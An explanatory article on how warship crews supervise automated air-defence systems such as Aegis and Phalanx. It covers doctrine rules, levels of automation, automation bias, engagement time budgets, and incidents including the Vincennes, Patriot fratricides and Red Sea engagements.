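# Human supervision of automated weapons and sensors on warships

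## What is automated on a warship, and what does it mean to supervise it?

A modern warship defends itself against aircraft and missiles with radars, computers, launchers and guns that work as one linked system. The best documented is Aegis. The US Navy first sent it to sea in the cruiser USS *Ticonderoga* in 1983, and its cruisers and destroyers still carry it. The Royal Navy's Type 45 destroyers do a similar job with a missile system called Sea Viper. Such a system finds an approaching object, tracks it, computes whether and when a weapon could hit it, and guides the weapon there. In some modes it does all of this without a further human order. A crew watches over it from the operations room, a compartment full of consoles that the US Navy calls the combat information center (CIC).

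Two events of the 1980s show what can go wrong there. In 1987 two Exocet anti-ship missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* and nearly sank her. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner during a fight with Iranian boats. Calfee and Rowe (2004) cite both cases in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* to explain why they built a computer model of an Aegis cruiser's air-defence team. They argue that anti-ship missiles have become so fast that a human team cannot communicate, coordinate and react correctly in time, but that full automation would be dangerous because surroundings and tactical situations vary so much that air defence needs human judgement. If both claims are right, air defence needs both people and automation.

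### One missile, from detection to interception

Phillips's 1981 article *Battle Group Operations* considers a hostile missile that an aircraft launches 100 nautical miles from a group of ships. At Mach 3, the missile arrives in about 3 minutes, and the defenders must complete their whole response in that time. The US Navy calls the steps of this response the detect-to-engage sequence. Its training text *The Fire Control Problem* lists them as detection, localisation, classification, tracking, weapon selection and neutralisation.

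On an Aegis ship, the SPY-1 radar detects targets. A conventional rotating radar registers a target once per turn, and a separate radar must then track it for each engagement. SPY-1 has four fixed faces that send out beams in all directions at once. According to the Federation of American Scientists page *AN/SPY-1 Radar*, the radar switches from detecting to tracking automatically, for hundreds of targets at a time. A radar systems controller operates SPY-1. The electronic warfare supervisor has separate evidence from a receiver that picks up radio emissions, including those of a hostile fire-control radar.

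The detection now becomes a track, the combat system's record of one object, with a number, position, speed, height and assigned identity. A computer called Command and Decision keeps these records. *Naval Theater Ballistic Missile Defense (TBMD)* (Brintzinghoffer, 1996) describes how it matches the ship's own tracks against those from outside and passes the result to the weapons. The outside tracks come over data links such as Link 16, which a tactical information coordinator runs. If the matching fails, one aircraft can appear as two tracks, or two aircraft can be merged into a single track.

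Identification depends more on people. The identification supervisor sends an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and may then call the unknown aircraft by radio to question or warn it. Neither a missile nor an airliner with a broken transponder will answer the query, so the team also has to weigh course, speed, height, point of origin and emissions. Calfee and Rowe modelled this judgement as a weighted sum, using thresholds from experienced operators and naval practice. In their model, a score of 460 makes a contact neutral at the lowest threat level, suspect at the middle one and hostile at the highest, so the label depends partly on what the crew already expects.

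The decision to engage then belongs to the tactical action officer (TAO), who answers to the captain, or to a more senior officer if the ship is coordinating the defence of a group. By then, a second computer, the Weapon Control System, has worked out whether the ship can hit the missile and has scheduled the shot. The missile systems supervisor fires when ordered. The Weapon Control System steers the interceptor through most of its flight with commands sent through SPY-1.

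Some interceptors need help from the ship in the last part of their flight. The Weapon Control System assigns them a Mark 99 fire control set, which points a strong beam of radio energy at the target so that the interceptor can home on it. In *Like a high beam in the dark* (Watermolen, 2025), a Navy engineer compares SPY-1 to a car's ordinary headlights and the Mark 99 to its high beams. The Weapon Control System then assesses whether the target has been destroyed, and the ship may fire again. Calfee and Rowe's model gives each interceptor a 0.70 chance of a hit and lets the ship fire two at a target before it fires a second pair. If the shots are independent, both interceptors in the first pair miss 9% of the time. The 0.70 is a stand-in, since Calfee and Rowe simplified the equipment to avoid classified data, but the chance that both miss explains why a ship carries another defense against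 missiles that get past its interceptors.

That last defence is a close-in weapon system (CIWS), a short-range mount with its own sensors. The Phalanx gun is the best-known example. In the model, its range is one nautical mile, which Phillips's missile would cross in less than two seconds. Nobody can usefully approve a shot in that time, so the crew has to make its decision earlier, when it sets the mount to fire by itself.

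Phillips breaks the sequence into about a dozen operations. Perhaps four of them require judgement: deciding what the object is, how dangerous it is, whether to shoot, and which ship should shoot. On an Aegis ship, computers can perform most of the others.

### The people in the operations room

The captain cannot sit at a console day and night. According to FAS's *Division Officer Training*, a US Navy lesson sheet for junior officers, the tactical action officer (TAO) represents the captain in using the weapons and defending the ship. The captain appoints TAOs in writing and usually gives them authority to release weapons. In ordinary peacetime steaming, a more junior watch officer may run the room, but the TAO takes charge in wartime or at battle stations.

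The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator works under the TAO, directing detection and managing identification. The identification supervisor and the missile systems supervisor do the tasks already described, and a combat systems coordinator monitors the condition of the equipment. Calfee and Rowe count 11 posts on a cruiser that leads the air defence of a carrier group. These include a second TAO and a second anti-air warfare coordinator, who classify contacts and release weapons for the whole group.

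British ships use different titles. According to Forces News' *Guns N' Missiles*, the principal warfare officer on a Type 45 makes the key decisions and takes the ship into action. The post is roughly equivalent to the American TAO. A Sea Viper controller operates the missile system. Petty Officer Lewis Cheatham, a Sea Viper controller on HMS *Duncan*, told Forces News in *How the Navy tackles drone threats from operations room of £1.4bn destroyer* that the team sometimes has to react very quickly, and that he trusted its training.

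Under this division of labour, the missile systems supervisor has the firing controls but acts on orders from the TAO, who knows the situation through displays and spoken reports. Brintzinghoffer notes that the large screens and status boards for commanders and TAOs take their data from Command and Decision, so an error in the track file also appears on the TAO's screen. The lesson sheet lists sources that bypass the computer, including lookouts, radio calls and intelligence reports, but a TAO may not be able to consult them in 3 minutes.

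### Why navies automated

The first reason to automate was speed. Phillips traces the problem to Okinawa in 1945. He counts the Japanese suicide aircraft there as guided anti-ship missiles steered by their pilots, and the battle as the only major one the US Navy had fought against such a weapon by 1981. Later missiles needed no pilot and were much faster. The number of targets also grew. Phillips expected a group of ships to have to run several dozen engagements at once, and the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* fact file lists a radar capacity of more than 100 targets. The Navy's earlier missile systems, Talos, Terrier and Tartar, could not share this load well because their makers had developed them separately. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article from the Navy's engineering centre at Dahlgren, describes Aegis as automation that "minimizes operator dependency" and adds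 cheap drones and hypersonic missiles to the list of threats. Smaller crews are another motive, though the evidence for it is thinner. Calfee and Rowe report that one programme of experimental consoles cut the air-defence team by two or three people while the team's performance improved.

### What supervision means

Engineers call the crew's remaining role supervisory control. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, follow Sheridan's earlier work in defining it as a process in which a person intermittently gives a computer commands and receives feedback while the computer runs the task. The person sets goals and limits, monitors, and steps in when necessary. An Aegis operator does this when entering a doctrine statement, an if-then rule that triggers an automatic action when a track meets set conditions. Operators can review,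 change, activate and switch off these rules, as Brintzinghoffer describes.

A supervisor therefore exercises control both when setting the rule and when watching it run. Engineers limit both kinds of control before the ship sails. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that argues for certifying such systems before the government buys them, claims that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. That seems right for the design of sensors and displays, but it is less true of doctrine statements, which the crew can rewrite at sea.

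Writers on autonomous weapons classify systems by how much control a person has. With a human *in* the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene. These categories correspond to ranges on a ten-step scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At step five the computer acts if the person approves, at step six it allows a limited time for a veto before acting, and at step ten it acts without regard to the person.

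The Ship Self-Defense System, which the US Navy fits to aircraft carriers and other ships, can run with its operators in the loop or on the loop. According to the training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, it either recommends an engagement to them or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons and launches decoys itself. In automatic mode, an operator who is watching and has time to object is on the loop, but if the missile is two seconds away, the same operator is effectively out of the loop. *Out of the loop* also has a stronger sense, in which a weapon is wholly beyond human control. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, a 2025 book, describes this as still largely a conceptual possibility, but it also describes a steady loss of ways to intervene.

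Keeping a person in the loop sometimes makes the result worse, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks that uses ship self-defence at superhuman speed as its example. The example is convincing for the final seconds of an attack, but much less so for identification, because a machine's speed doesn't help if the track is an airliner.

To judge such a case, a supervisor needs situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For Phillips's missile, the first level is noticing the new track, the second is recognising an attack, and the third is predicting which ship the missile will reach and when. A TAO can notice the track without recognising the attack. Situation awareness is hard to measure. Cummings and her colleagues warn that questioning operators during a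 task may disturb it, and that operators' ratings of their own awareness reflect how they judge more than what they know.

Automation bias, a different failing, is relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the machine. An identification supervisor would show this bias by leaving a "hostile" label on a track even though the aircraft is climbing along an airline route and answering radio calls. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious errors. They compare the US Army's Patriot missile batteries with the Navy's Aegis ships and conclude that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their doctrine, training and certification can build in the bias.

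### A test for effective supervision

A person at a console may therefore control a great deal or almost nothing. Bode and Watts (2021) examined 28 air defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* and concluded that decades of automation had gradually diminished human control over particular uses of force. They published with Drone Wars UK, a campaigning group, and worked from a qualitative catalogue, so their study indicates that control declined but does not measure how quickly. Judging particular ships and incidents requires something more specific.

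A person can supervise a weapon effectively only if they have an accurate picture of the situation, enough time, a working way to stop the weapon, and the authority and willingness to stop it. This is a working test for the cases discussed here. Military policy and international law have their own standards.

Patriot, although a land system, shows that operators can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. Cummings and her colleagues report that in its automatic mode, operators were entitled to veto the computer's decision to fire but had only about 15 seconds to do so. Radars of neighbouring batteries could put false targets on their screens, and 15 seconds was too short to sort these out or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The US Army afterwards described its soldiers as "100%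 reliant" on the system, which also casts doubt on their willingness to overrule it.

On a warship, the four conditions may be split between people. An identification supervisor can understand the situation correctly while the TAO, who has the authority, misunderstands it. The supervisor then has to correct the TAO before the missile leaves the launcher.

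## Which steps can the combat system take alone, and where can a person stop it?

On an Aegis ship, if-then rules called doctrine statements determine which steps wait for a person. Whether the identification supervisor can correct the TAO in time depends partly on which statements are active. The US Navy training text *Fire Control Systems* describes Aegis as the Navy's first system capable of a fully automatic reaction to intense air attack. Operators use doctrine statements to control the programs that run the SPY-1 radar, Command and Decision, and the Weapon Control System, so a rule can affect how the ship searches, how it labels a track and when it launches a missile.

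Some steps run automatically whatever rules the crew has entered. Just after the Second World War, crews coordinated separate sensors and weapons by hand. Young (1992) explains in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* that this became impossible once radars directed the anti-air weapons, because only computers could do the calculations needed to coordinate a radar and a missile. Aegis also tests its own equipment continuously and switches to backups when it detects a failure. Few people would want a sailor to approve each of these steps. The decisions that matter for human control are what a track is and whether to shoot at it, and a crew can use doctrine statements to hand either one to the system.

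### Five kinds of doctrine statement

Kahn and colleagues describe five kinds, based on a 1991 Navy training manual and a 2003 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, so newer ships' software may divide the work differently. When none of the five is active, an operator evaluates each track and assigns its identity from its location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions.

Under an IFF doctrine, the crew chooses a geographic area in advance, and the system queries any track inside it without waiting for an order. Nobody can take back a query, but a needless one does little harm, and an operator can repeat it or call the aircraft by radio. The result matters more than the query because a missing reply stays on the track's record, and another rule may act on it.

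An identification doctrine goes further and labels the track. The crew decides beforehand which combinations of location, speed, course and IFF reply make a track a friend, an unknown or a hostile, and the system applies these rules to each new track. A person can still change the label, and Kahn and colleagues note that sailors can identify tracks by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. But somebody has to notice that the label is wrong, and a track that fits its rule is unlikely to trigger an alarm. The published list of inputs for this doctrine also leaves out electronic emissions, which an operator would consider when identifying a track by hand. If the list is complete, a person has to think to check for an airliner's weather radar before it can count as evidence that the aircraft is not hostile.

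Drop-track doctrine removes tracks from the operator's display when they match the crew's description of a false track, such as an echo from bad weather. It may be the hardest of the five to correct, because an operator can question a wrong label on the display but can't see a track that has been removed. A small, slow drone could resemble clutter closely enough to be dropped. Switching the rule off should bring such tracks back, but someone would first have to suspect that the rule was hiding a real contact.

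CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a think-tank report on accidents with complex systems, describes how a repair tag hid an indicator light during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The light would have shown operators that an emergency cooling valve was closed. They had the authority and a working way to open the valve, but it took them eight minutes to discover that it was closed.

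Auto SM doctrine is the first of the five to concern weapons. SM stands for Standard Missile, the family of interceptors that Aegis ships carry. The crew sets criteria in advance for what makes a track threatening. The system identifies tracks that meet them and notifies an operator, who decides whether to fire. If the operator doesn't respond, the system doesn't launch a missile. This is step five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The operator can veto any proposed shot, but the system proposes shots only at tracks that meet the criteria, and a busy operator may not look for attackers that don't.

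Under Auto-Special doctrine, the system fires by itself at any track that meets the crew's conditions, and a person can halt the engagement. This is close to step six of the scale, except that Kahn and colleagues mention no guaranteed pause for a veto, so the operator may have only the time that the system itself needs between matching the track and launching. (The Army's Patriot has parallel modes for both Auto SM and Auto-Special.)

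The two weapon doctrines may use the same radar, missile and conditions, but they differ in what happens when nobody in the operations room is paying attention. The likely result under Auto SM is that an incoming missile gets through, while under Auto-Special it is that the ship shoots at something it should have left alone. A captain who expects a mass attack therefore has good reason to prefer Auto-Special, and a captain patrolling under a busy air route has good reason to prefer Auto SM.

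CNAS points out that people tend to make mistakes in their own individual ways, while identical machines can repeat one mistake across a whole force. The argument concerns fleets of autonomous weapons and applies less strongly to a crewed ship, where somebody can switch off a bad rule after the first wrong shot. Even so, a tired operator may misjudge one aircraft and judge the next correctly, but a badly written doctrine statement will make the system misjudge every aircraft that fits it until someone rewrites it.

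### One rule and three aircraft

The following rule is an invention with round numbers, and it doesn't reproduce any navy's settings.

An invented example of a rule is to engage any track that is faster than 400 knots, is below 10,000 feet, is on a bearing between 000 and 090 degrees from the ship (between north and east), and has given no valid military IFF reply.

Suppose three aircraft approach while the crew has this rule active under Auto-Special. The first is an anti-ship missile skimming the waves. The second is an airliner climbing from a coastal airport with a working transponder. The third is a friendly fighter returning home with a failed transponder.

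| Track | Speed | Height | Bearing | Military IFF reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 600 knots (meets condition) | 50 feet (meets condition) | 040 (meets condition) | None (meets condition) | Ship fires |
| Airliner | 300 knots (does not meet it) | 8,000 feet (meets condition) | 060 (meets condition) | None, civil code only (meets condition) | Ship does not fire |
| Friendly jet | 500 knots (meets condition) | 3,000 feet (meets condition) | 050 (meets condition) | None (meets condition) | Ship fires |

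The rule correctly fires on the missile and spares the airliner, but it would also kill the friendly pilot. It spares the airliner only because the airliner flies at 300 knots, below the 400-knot minimum. Suppose intelligence officers warn of an attack by slower weapons that fly at 280 knots. The current minimum would let them through, but if the crew lowered it to 250 knots, the airliner would meet all four conditions. No minimum speed can include a weapon at 280 knots and exclude an airliner at 300, so the crew has to use something else to tell them apart.

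The rule's height ceiling excludes some airliners. An airliner in cruise might fly at 480 knots, fast enough to meet the speed condition, but at 35,000 feet it is far above the ceiling. The ceiling would also exempt a missile that approaches at high altitude and then dives on the ship. It doesn't exclude an airliner that has just taken off and is still below it. At a climb rate of 2,000 feet per minute, the airliner in the table will pass 10,000 feet one minute later. An officer who watched it for that minute would see a steady climb, which is typical of a departing airliner and ill-suited to attacking a ship. The invented rule tests only the present height, so the climb makes no difference until the airliner crosses the ceiling.

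The bearing condition limits automatic fire to the direction from which the crew expects an attack, so the system will not fire automatically at a missile that flies around the ship and arrives on a bearing of 100 degrees. Friendly aircraft returning from a raid are likely to come from the same direction as the enemy. The crew could exempt a corridor for them, ten degrees wide and centred on 050. Because bearings spread out from the ship, this corridor would be about 3.5 nautical miles across at 20 nautical miles and about 10 across at 60. The system would not fire automatically at friendly aircraft that kept to the corridor, but it would not fire automatically at an enemy missile there either.

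The IFF condition is meant to protect friendly aircraft, but it protects only those whose equipment works. Silence can mean that an aircraft is hostile, that it is friendly but has a broken transponder, or that the ship's own interrogator is faulty. A civil airliner answers the civil query with a code number but does not carry equipment for the encrypted military reply, so it meets this condition even when all its equipment works. The crew could change the wording to "no reply of any kind". That would exempt the airliner even at the lower speed setting, but it would also exempt an attacker who transmits a civil code.

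Putting a person in charge might not save the friendly jet. The 1991 training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warns that IFF equipment may malfunction, and it recommends getting as many air units as possible onto a contact that has not replied. If time is short, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". An officer who followed this instruction with no other evidence would wrongly treat the jet as an enemy, the same result the rule produces. Having a person there helps because the officer may have other evidence. The jet may have reported its position over Link 16 a few minutes earlier, the carrier may have announced when its aircraft would return, or the pilot may answer on the radio.

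How much of this evidence the crew can use depends on the action that follows "then" in the doctrine statement. If the crew uses the four conditions in an identification doctrine, the system labels the friendly jet hostile, and anyone on the team can challenge the label before the TAO decides whether to engage. Under Auto SM, the system proposes a shot, and an operator has to turn it down. Under Auto-Special, someone has to stop a shot the system is already preparing. The mistake about the jet is the same in all three cases, but each case gives the crew fewer chances to catch it than the one before.

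One rule can also use the result of another. Suppose an identification doctrine labels the jet hostile because it gave no reply, and an Auto SM doctrine proposes engaging any fast, low, hostile track. The TAO then sees a hostile symbol and a recommendation to fire. Both rest on the same missing reply, although they look like two separate reasons to shoot. The recommendation adds only the jet's speed and height, which the TAO could already see.

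### The close-in gun

In an Aegis engagement, information passes through several computers and people, and any of those people might catch an error. Phalanx, a close-in weapon system, is much more compact. It is essentially a stand-alone weapon, with its own radar and gun on one mount and two control panels, one local and one remote. It searches for targets, tracks them, evaluates them and fires. Its radar follows both the target and its own bullets, and the mount uses the difference to correct its aim. The crew can run it in manual or automatic mode. In manual mode, Phalanx finds and tracks the target, and an operator gives the order to fire. In automatic mode, it completes the whole sequence without an order. Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun system that several European navies have used, runs a similar automatic sequence.

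Phalanx differs most from the invented rule in the evaluation step. It judges an object mainly by its movement, checking whether it is approaching, whether its speed is in the right range and whether its path could bring it into the ship. It does not check for an IFF reply. The climbing airliner would be in no danger because it is not flying towards the ship and is miles outside the gun's range. The friendly jet could be in danger if it flew low and directly at the ship, and repairing its transponder would make no difference. The crew has to keep friendly forces safe by controlling when the mount is in automatic mode and by keeping aircraft away from it. This went wrong in some later incidents.

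*Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, a paper from CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, counts the local defence of ships among the uses of autonomy with limited risk. It cites Aegis and Phalanx as existing systems that can defend a ship automatically, and argues that the risk of collateral damage is relatively low when a ship at sea defends itself against missiles and torpedoes. This is persuasive for a gun that can hit only very close targets, and for any weapon in empty ocean. It is less persuasive for an Aegis ship near a coast, because its interceptors reach much farther than a gun and the aircraft in the table could all be within their range at once.

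### Stopping an engagement

The crew can most reliably prevent a wrong shot before any aircraft matches the rule, by narrowing its conditions or switching it off. Once a track has matched, a person can still halt the engagement. A halt before launch is completely effective, but after launch the outcome depends on which order the person gives.

In American air-defence usage, *cease fire* tells a unit to stop firing at a target but keep tracking it, and missiles already in flight may continue to the intercept. *Hold fire* is an emergency order to stop firing and, if technically possible, to keep missiles already in flight from hitting. *Break engage* ends the engagement of one track, which frees the weapon for another target. A cease fire suits a crew that has already sent enough missiles at a real attacker. If the crew realises that the target is a friendly jet, it needs a hold fire, because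 missiles in flight could still hit the jet after a cease fire. A break engage would reliably save the jet if ordered before launch, but after launch its effect would depend on whether the ship also stopped guiding the missile.

How late the crew can stop an engagement depends on the weapon. An interceptor that needs the Mark 99's beam will probably miss if the ship stops guiding it. An interceptor with its own radar can finish the engagement without the beam, so the crew loses influence over it earlier unless they can order it to destroy itself. For Phalanx, a hold fire order stops further rounds but cannot affect those already in the air.

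The crew also has very little time to give such an order. An interceptor that averages Mach 3 covers 20 nautical miles in about 36 seconds and 5 nautical miles in about 9. In that time, somebody has to realise the mistake, tell the person with authority and get an operator to act. A mistaken veto is dangerous too, because if the supposed friend is actually a missile, the crew has lost its interceptor and may not have time to launch another.

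Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies robotics at CNAS, thinks the ability to intervene separates these ships from the autonomous weapons that worry lawyers and generals. In an interview with Army AL&T, a US Army magazine, he rejected the idea that armed forces with Aegis already have such weapons. He said the comparison would be fair only if a crew switched the ship to "full auto-special", turned it towards enemy territory and got off. He conceded that Patriot and Aegis have had accidents, but argued that people can take back control of them directly and immediately. That control can prevent a second accident, because a crew that sees its ship fire on a friendly aircraft can switch the rule off before the ship fires on another. It gives much less protection to the pilot of the first aircraft, who may have 9 seconds.

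### Who does what in each mode

The modes described above automate different parts of the job, so a single step on Sheridan and Verplank's scale does not describe a whole ship well. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a scheme that fits these modes better. It divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the scheme is meant to help them decide which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them.

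The table below applies the scheme to the published descriptions of the modes. "High" means that the machine does most of the work.

| Mode | Gathering information | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification and manual firing | High | Low | Low | High once a person orders it |
| Identification doctrine and manual firing | High | High | Low | High once a person orders it |
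| Auto SM | High | High | Medium: system proposes, person decides | High once a person orders it |
| Auto-Special | High | High | High, with a veto | High |
| Phalanx, manual mode | High | High | Medium: person gives the order to fire | High once a person orders it |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | High | High | High, with a veto if there is time | High |

The second row is the most worrying. On a ship in this mode, the TAO makes every decision to fire, so a human is in the loop, but the identification is almost automatic. If the rule has labelled the friendly jet hostile, the TAO may still shoot it down, because the decision depends on that label. Something similar happened on land in 2003, when a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado. According to CNAS, the battery needed human approval for each engagement, and the operator accepted the system's wrong identification.

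Manual firing is therefore weak evidence of human control unless a person also checks the identification. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that, for military AI, a definition of autonomy that stops at the weapon misses the software layer where the lethal decision is made. On an Aegis ship, that layer could be an identification doctrine that somebody activated hours earlier.

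This also complicates a recommendation that engineers have drawn from the four-function scheme. For command systems that control robotic vehicles, they have proposed highly automating the gathering and analysis of information, but automating decisions only moderately unless the machine is perfectly reliable. Auto SM closely matches this advice. In air defence, however, analysis and decision are hard to separate. Once the team believes that a fast, low track approaching the ship is hostile, little is left to decide. A system that labels tracks "hostile" may therefore need a lower error rate than one that only sorts information.

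Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels of automation more seriously than he expected. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with David Kaber, another researcher in the field, that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match what happens in practice. A reader can therefore tell from the table that a crew has handed identification to the machine, but not whether the TAO will question the label on the friendly jet. Two TAOs in the same mode may act differently if one has just heard the pilot on the radio and the other is busy with a second attack.

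## How much time and attention does a supervisor have?

A tactical action officer (TAO) who is busy with a second attack may never question the label on a friendly jet. Doing so requires time before the interceptor must be launched and enough spare attention to notice that something is wrong. The time available depends mostly on speed and the curve of the Earth. Attention depends on how many tracks there are, how long the watch has lasted and how rested the crew is.

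### A time budget for one missile

Many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the water, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are close. Such a missile comes over the radar horizon at a distance of about 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly so that they reach a little beyond the visible horizon.

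Suppose the radar is 16 metres above the sea and the missile flies at 4 metres. The square roots of these heights are 4 and 2, so the radar could first detect the missile at 4.12 × (4 + 2), or about 25 kilometres. The missile would then reach the ship in 82 seconds at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, or in 27 seconds at 900 metres per second. These round numbers are illustrative and don't describe a particular ship or missile.

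The crew doesn't get all of that time. Suppose the combat system needs 10 seconds to form a reliable track, and the crew wants to hit the missile at least 3 kilometres from the ship. An interceptor averaging 900 metres per second takes about 3 seconds to fly that far.

| Step | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the radar horizon to 3 km from the ship | 72 seconds | 24 seconds |
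| Left after 10 seconds to form a track | 62 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Left for people after the interceptor's flight | 59 seconds | 11 seconds |

The faster missile travels at three times the speed but leaves people less than a fifth as much time, because tracking takes 10 seconds for either missile.

A practised team can send an IFF query, make one radio call, report to the TAO and fire on the TAO's order in 59 seconds, but probably not in 11. Noticing the track, reporting it, deciding and pressing the button would take 12 seconds if each step took 3. If an automatic mode paused to allow a veto before firing at this missile, the pause could last at most 11 seconds, less than the 15 seconds that Patriot operators had.

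The time budget assumes that the ship fires only once. If the crew wants to see whether the first interceptors have hit before firing more, it has to start earlier. With 5 seconds allowed for assessing the result and launching again, the crew still has about 48 seconds against the slower missile. Against the faster one, the first interceptors would have to launch when the missile was 21 kilometres away, about 6 seconds before the ship had a track to fire at. Removing the crew from the decision would not help, because the radar and the interceptor use up all the time. The ship therefore gets only one attempt to intercept the faster missile before it has to depend on its close-in weapons.

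Better sensors can give a supervisor more time than faster reactions can. Doubling the radar's height to 32 metres would add 23 seconds against the slower missile and about 8 against the faster one. A radar aircraft at 2,500 metres could in principle detect either missile from 214 kilometres away, which would give a ship directly below it about 12 minutes' warning of the slower missile and 4 minutes' warning of the faster one. But the aircraft has to be in position, pick the missile out from the waves and pass the track to the ship over Link 16.

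### What captains in the Red Sea had

From late 2023 the US Navy defended shipping in the Red Sea against the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. Some Houthi weapons were ballistic missiles, which climb high and come down steeply, so the radar horizon limits their detection much less. According to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS *Mason*, told the television programme *60 Minutes* that his ship could detect such a missile one to two minutes out, and that he then had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do.

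Smith's decision therefore took between a thirteenth and a quarter of the warning time. He didn't say how the rest was spent, but much of it must go to tracking the missile, predicting where it will land and flying an interceptor to it. In 9 seconds, a captain can accept or reject what the team and the computers have prepared, but he can't check the track himself. Commander Jeremy Robertson of USS *Carney* came close to acknowledging this when he told reporters, including the military news site Task & Purpose, that the missiles' speed meant he had to have complete confidence in his tactical action officers, his watch teams and the ship's systems.

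Reporters aboard the destroyer USS *Laboon* wrote that sailors might have only seconds to confirm a launch, confer with other ships and open fire (Associated Press, *US Navy faces its most intense combat since World War II*).

Crews could gain time by learning the enemy's habits. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez told *60 Minutes* that when his ships first arrived, they would detect a surveillance drone and then come under missile attack 5 or 10 minutes later. His staff concluded that the Houthis were using the drones to aim. After that, a drone on the radar could give several minutes' warning, far more than any captain had once the missile was in the air. An enemy who knows this can send drones without launching missiles afterward, and a crew that has seen many such drones may become less alert.

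### USS *Gravely*

On 30 January 2024 a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. A senior defence official confirmed the engagement in Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives the speed of one Houthi cruise missile, the Al Mandeb 2, as around 1,100 kilometres per hour. This is about 306 metres per second, almost the same speed as the slower missile in the budget. At that speed, the missile that attacked the *Gravely* would have been about six seconds from the ship.

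On the budget's assumptions, the crew should have had nearly a minute to approve an earlier shot. American destroyers had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, according to a CNN report quoted in TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. With the budget's speeds and heights, a ship must launch about 25 seconds after the missile crosses the horizon to hit it at eight miles. Tracking takes 10 of those seconds, which leaves people about 15 to approve the shot. If the earlier missiles flew higher than 4 metres, the crews had longer.

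The official who spoke to Navy Times declined to say what used up the *Gravely*'s minute, but rejected the idea that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested that the missile might have flown so low that the ship detected it late, or that the ship might have tried its five-inch gun first and missed. *Close Call in the Red Sea*, an opinion piece in Naval News, also considers a radar failure, an inattentive crew and a launcher fault, and states that its explanations are speculative. It treats fatigue as a minor risk because automatic detection and warning systems support tired sailors. That is too optimistic, since a warning helps only if somebody is alert enough to act on it. Commander Brian Sánchez, who commanded the *Gravely*, discusses the engagement in the Sea Control podcast episode *Red Sea Combat with CDR Brian C. Sánchez*.

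The case can't confirm the 59 seconds, because the published reports don't give the time the crew first detected the missile. It does support the last part of the time budget. With six seconds left, only someone already watching that missile could have intervened. According to the Naval News piece, the shot was a necessity and hardly the captain's choice. If the mount was in automatic mode, the crew had made its choice earlier, when it switched that mode on. Such guns exist for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times", according to Kunstmann (2025) in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article from the US Navy's engineering centre at Dahlgren.

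### Slow drones

With the same heights and intercept distance, a drone flying at 50 metres per second gives people about 7 minutes, but they also have more to decide. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), a serving officer says that a missile from Yemen is easy to recognise by its origin and speed, but that drones behave like aeroplanes, which may be friendly or hostile.

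The crew of the destroyer USS *Thomas Hudner* spent most of their available time working out whether an approaching drone was hostile. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026) describes the encounter, based on an unnamed Navy official's account. On the night of 15 June 2025, the ship was off Israel, defending the country against Iranian missiles, while several unidentified drones circled her at 7,500 feet. Most of the drones kept away, but one dropped several thousand feet and accelerated towards the ship. The crew made a series of turns to judge whether it was attacking, concluded that it was hostile, and hit it with a missile less than a mile away. A second drone close behind was already too near for missiles. The five-inch gun destroyed it with its third shot, a few hundred feet from the ship.

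At 50 metres per second, a drone covers a mile in 32 seconds and 100 metres in 2. The crew started with many minutes to decide and ended with about as little time as the *Gravely*'s crew had. Their caution was reasonable, since the drone might have belonged to Israel or been passing by, but it came 3 kilometres closer for every minute they spent judging its intent. Naval News also writes that the ship's combat management system "decided" to use the gun, which leaves open whether a person gave the order.

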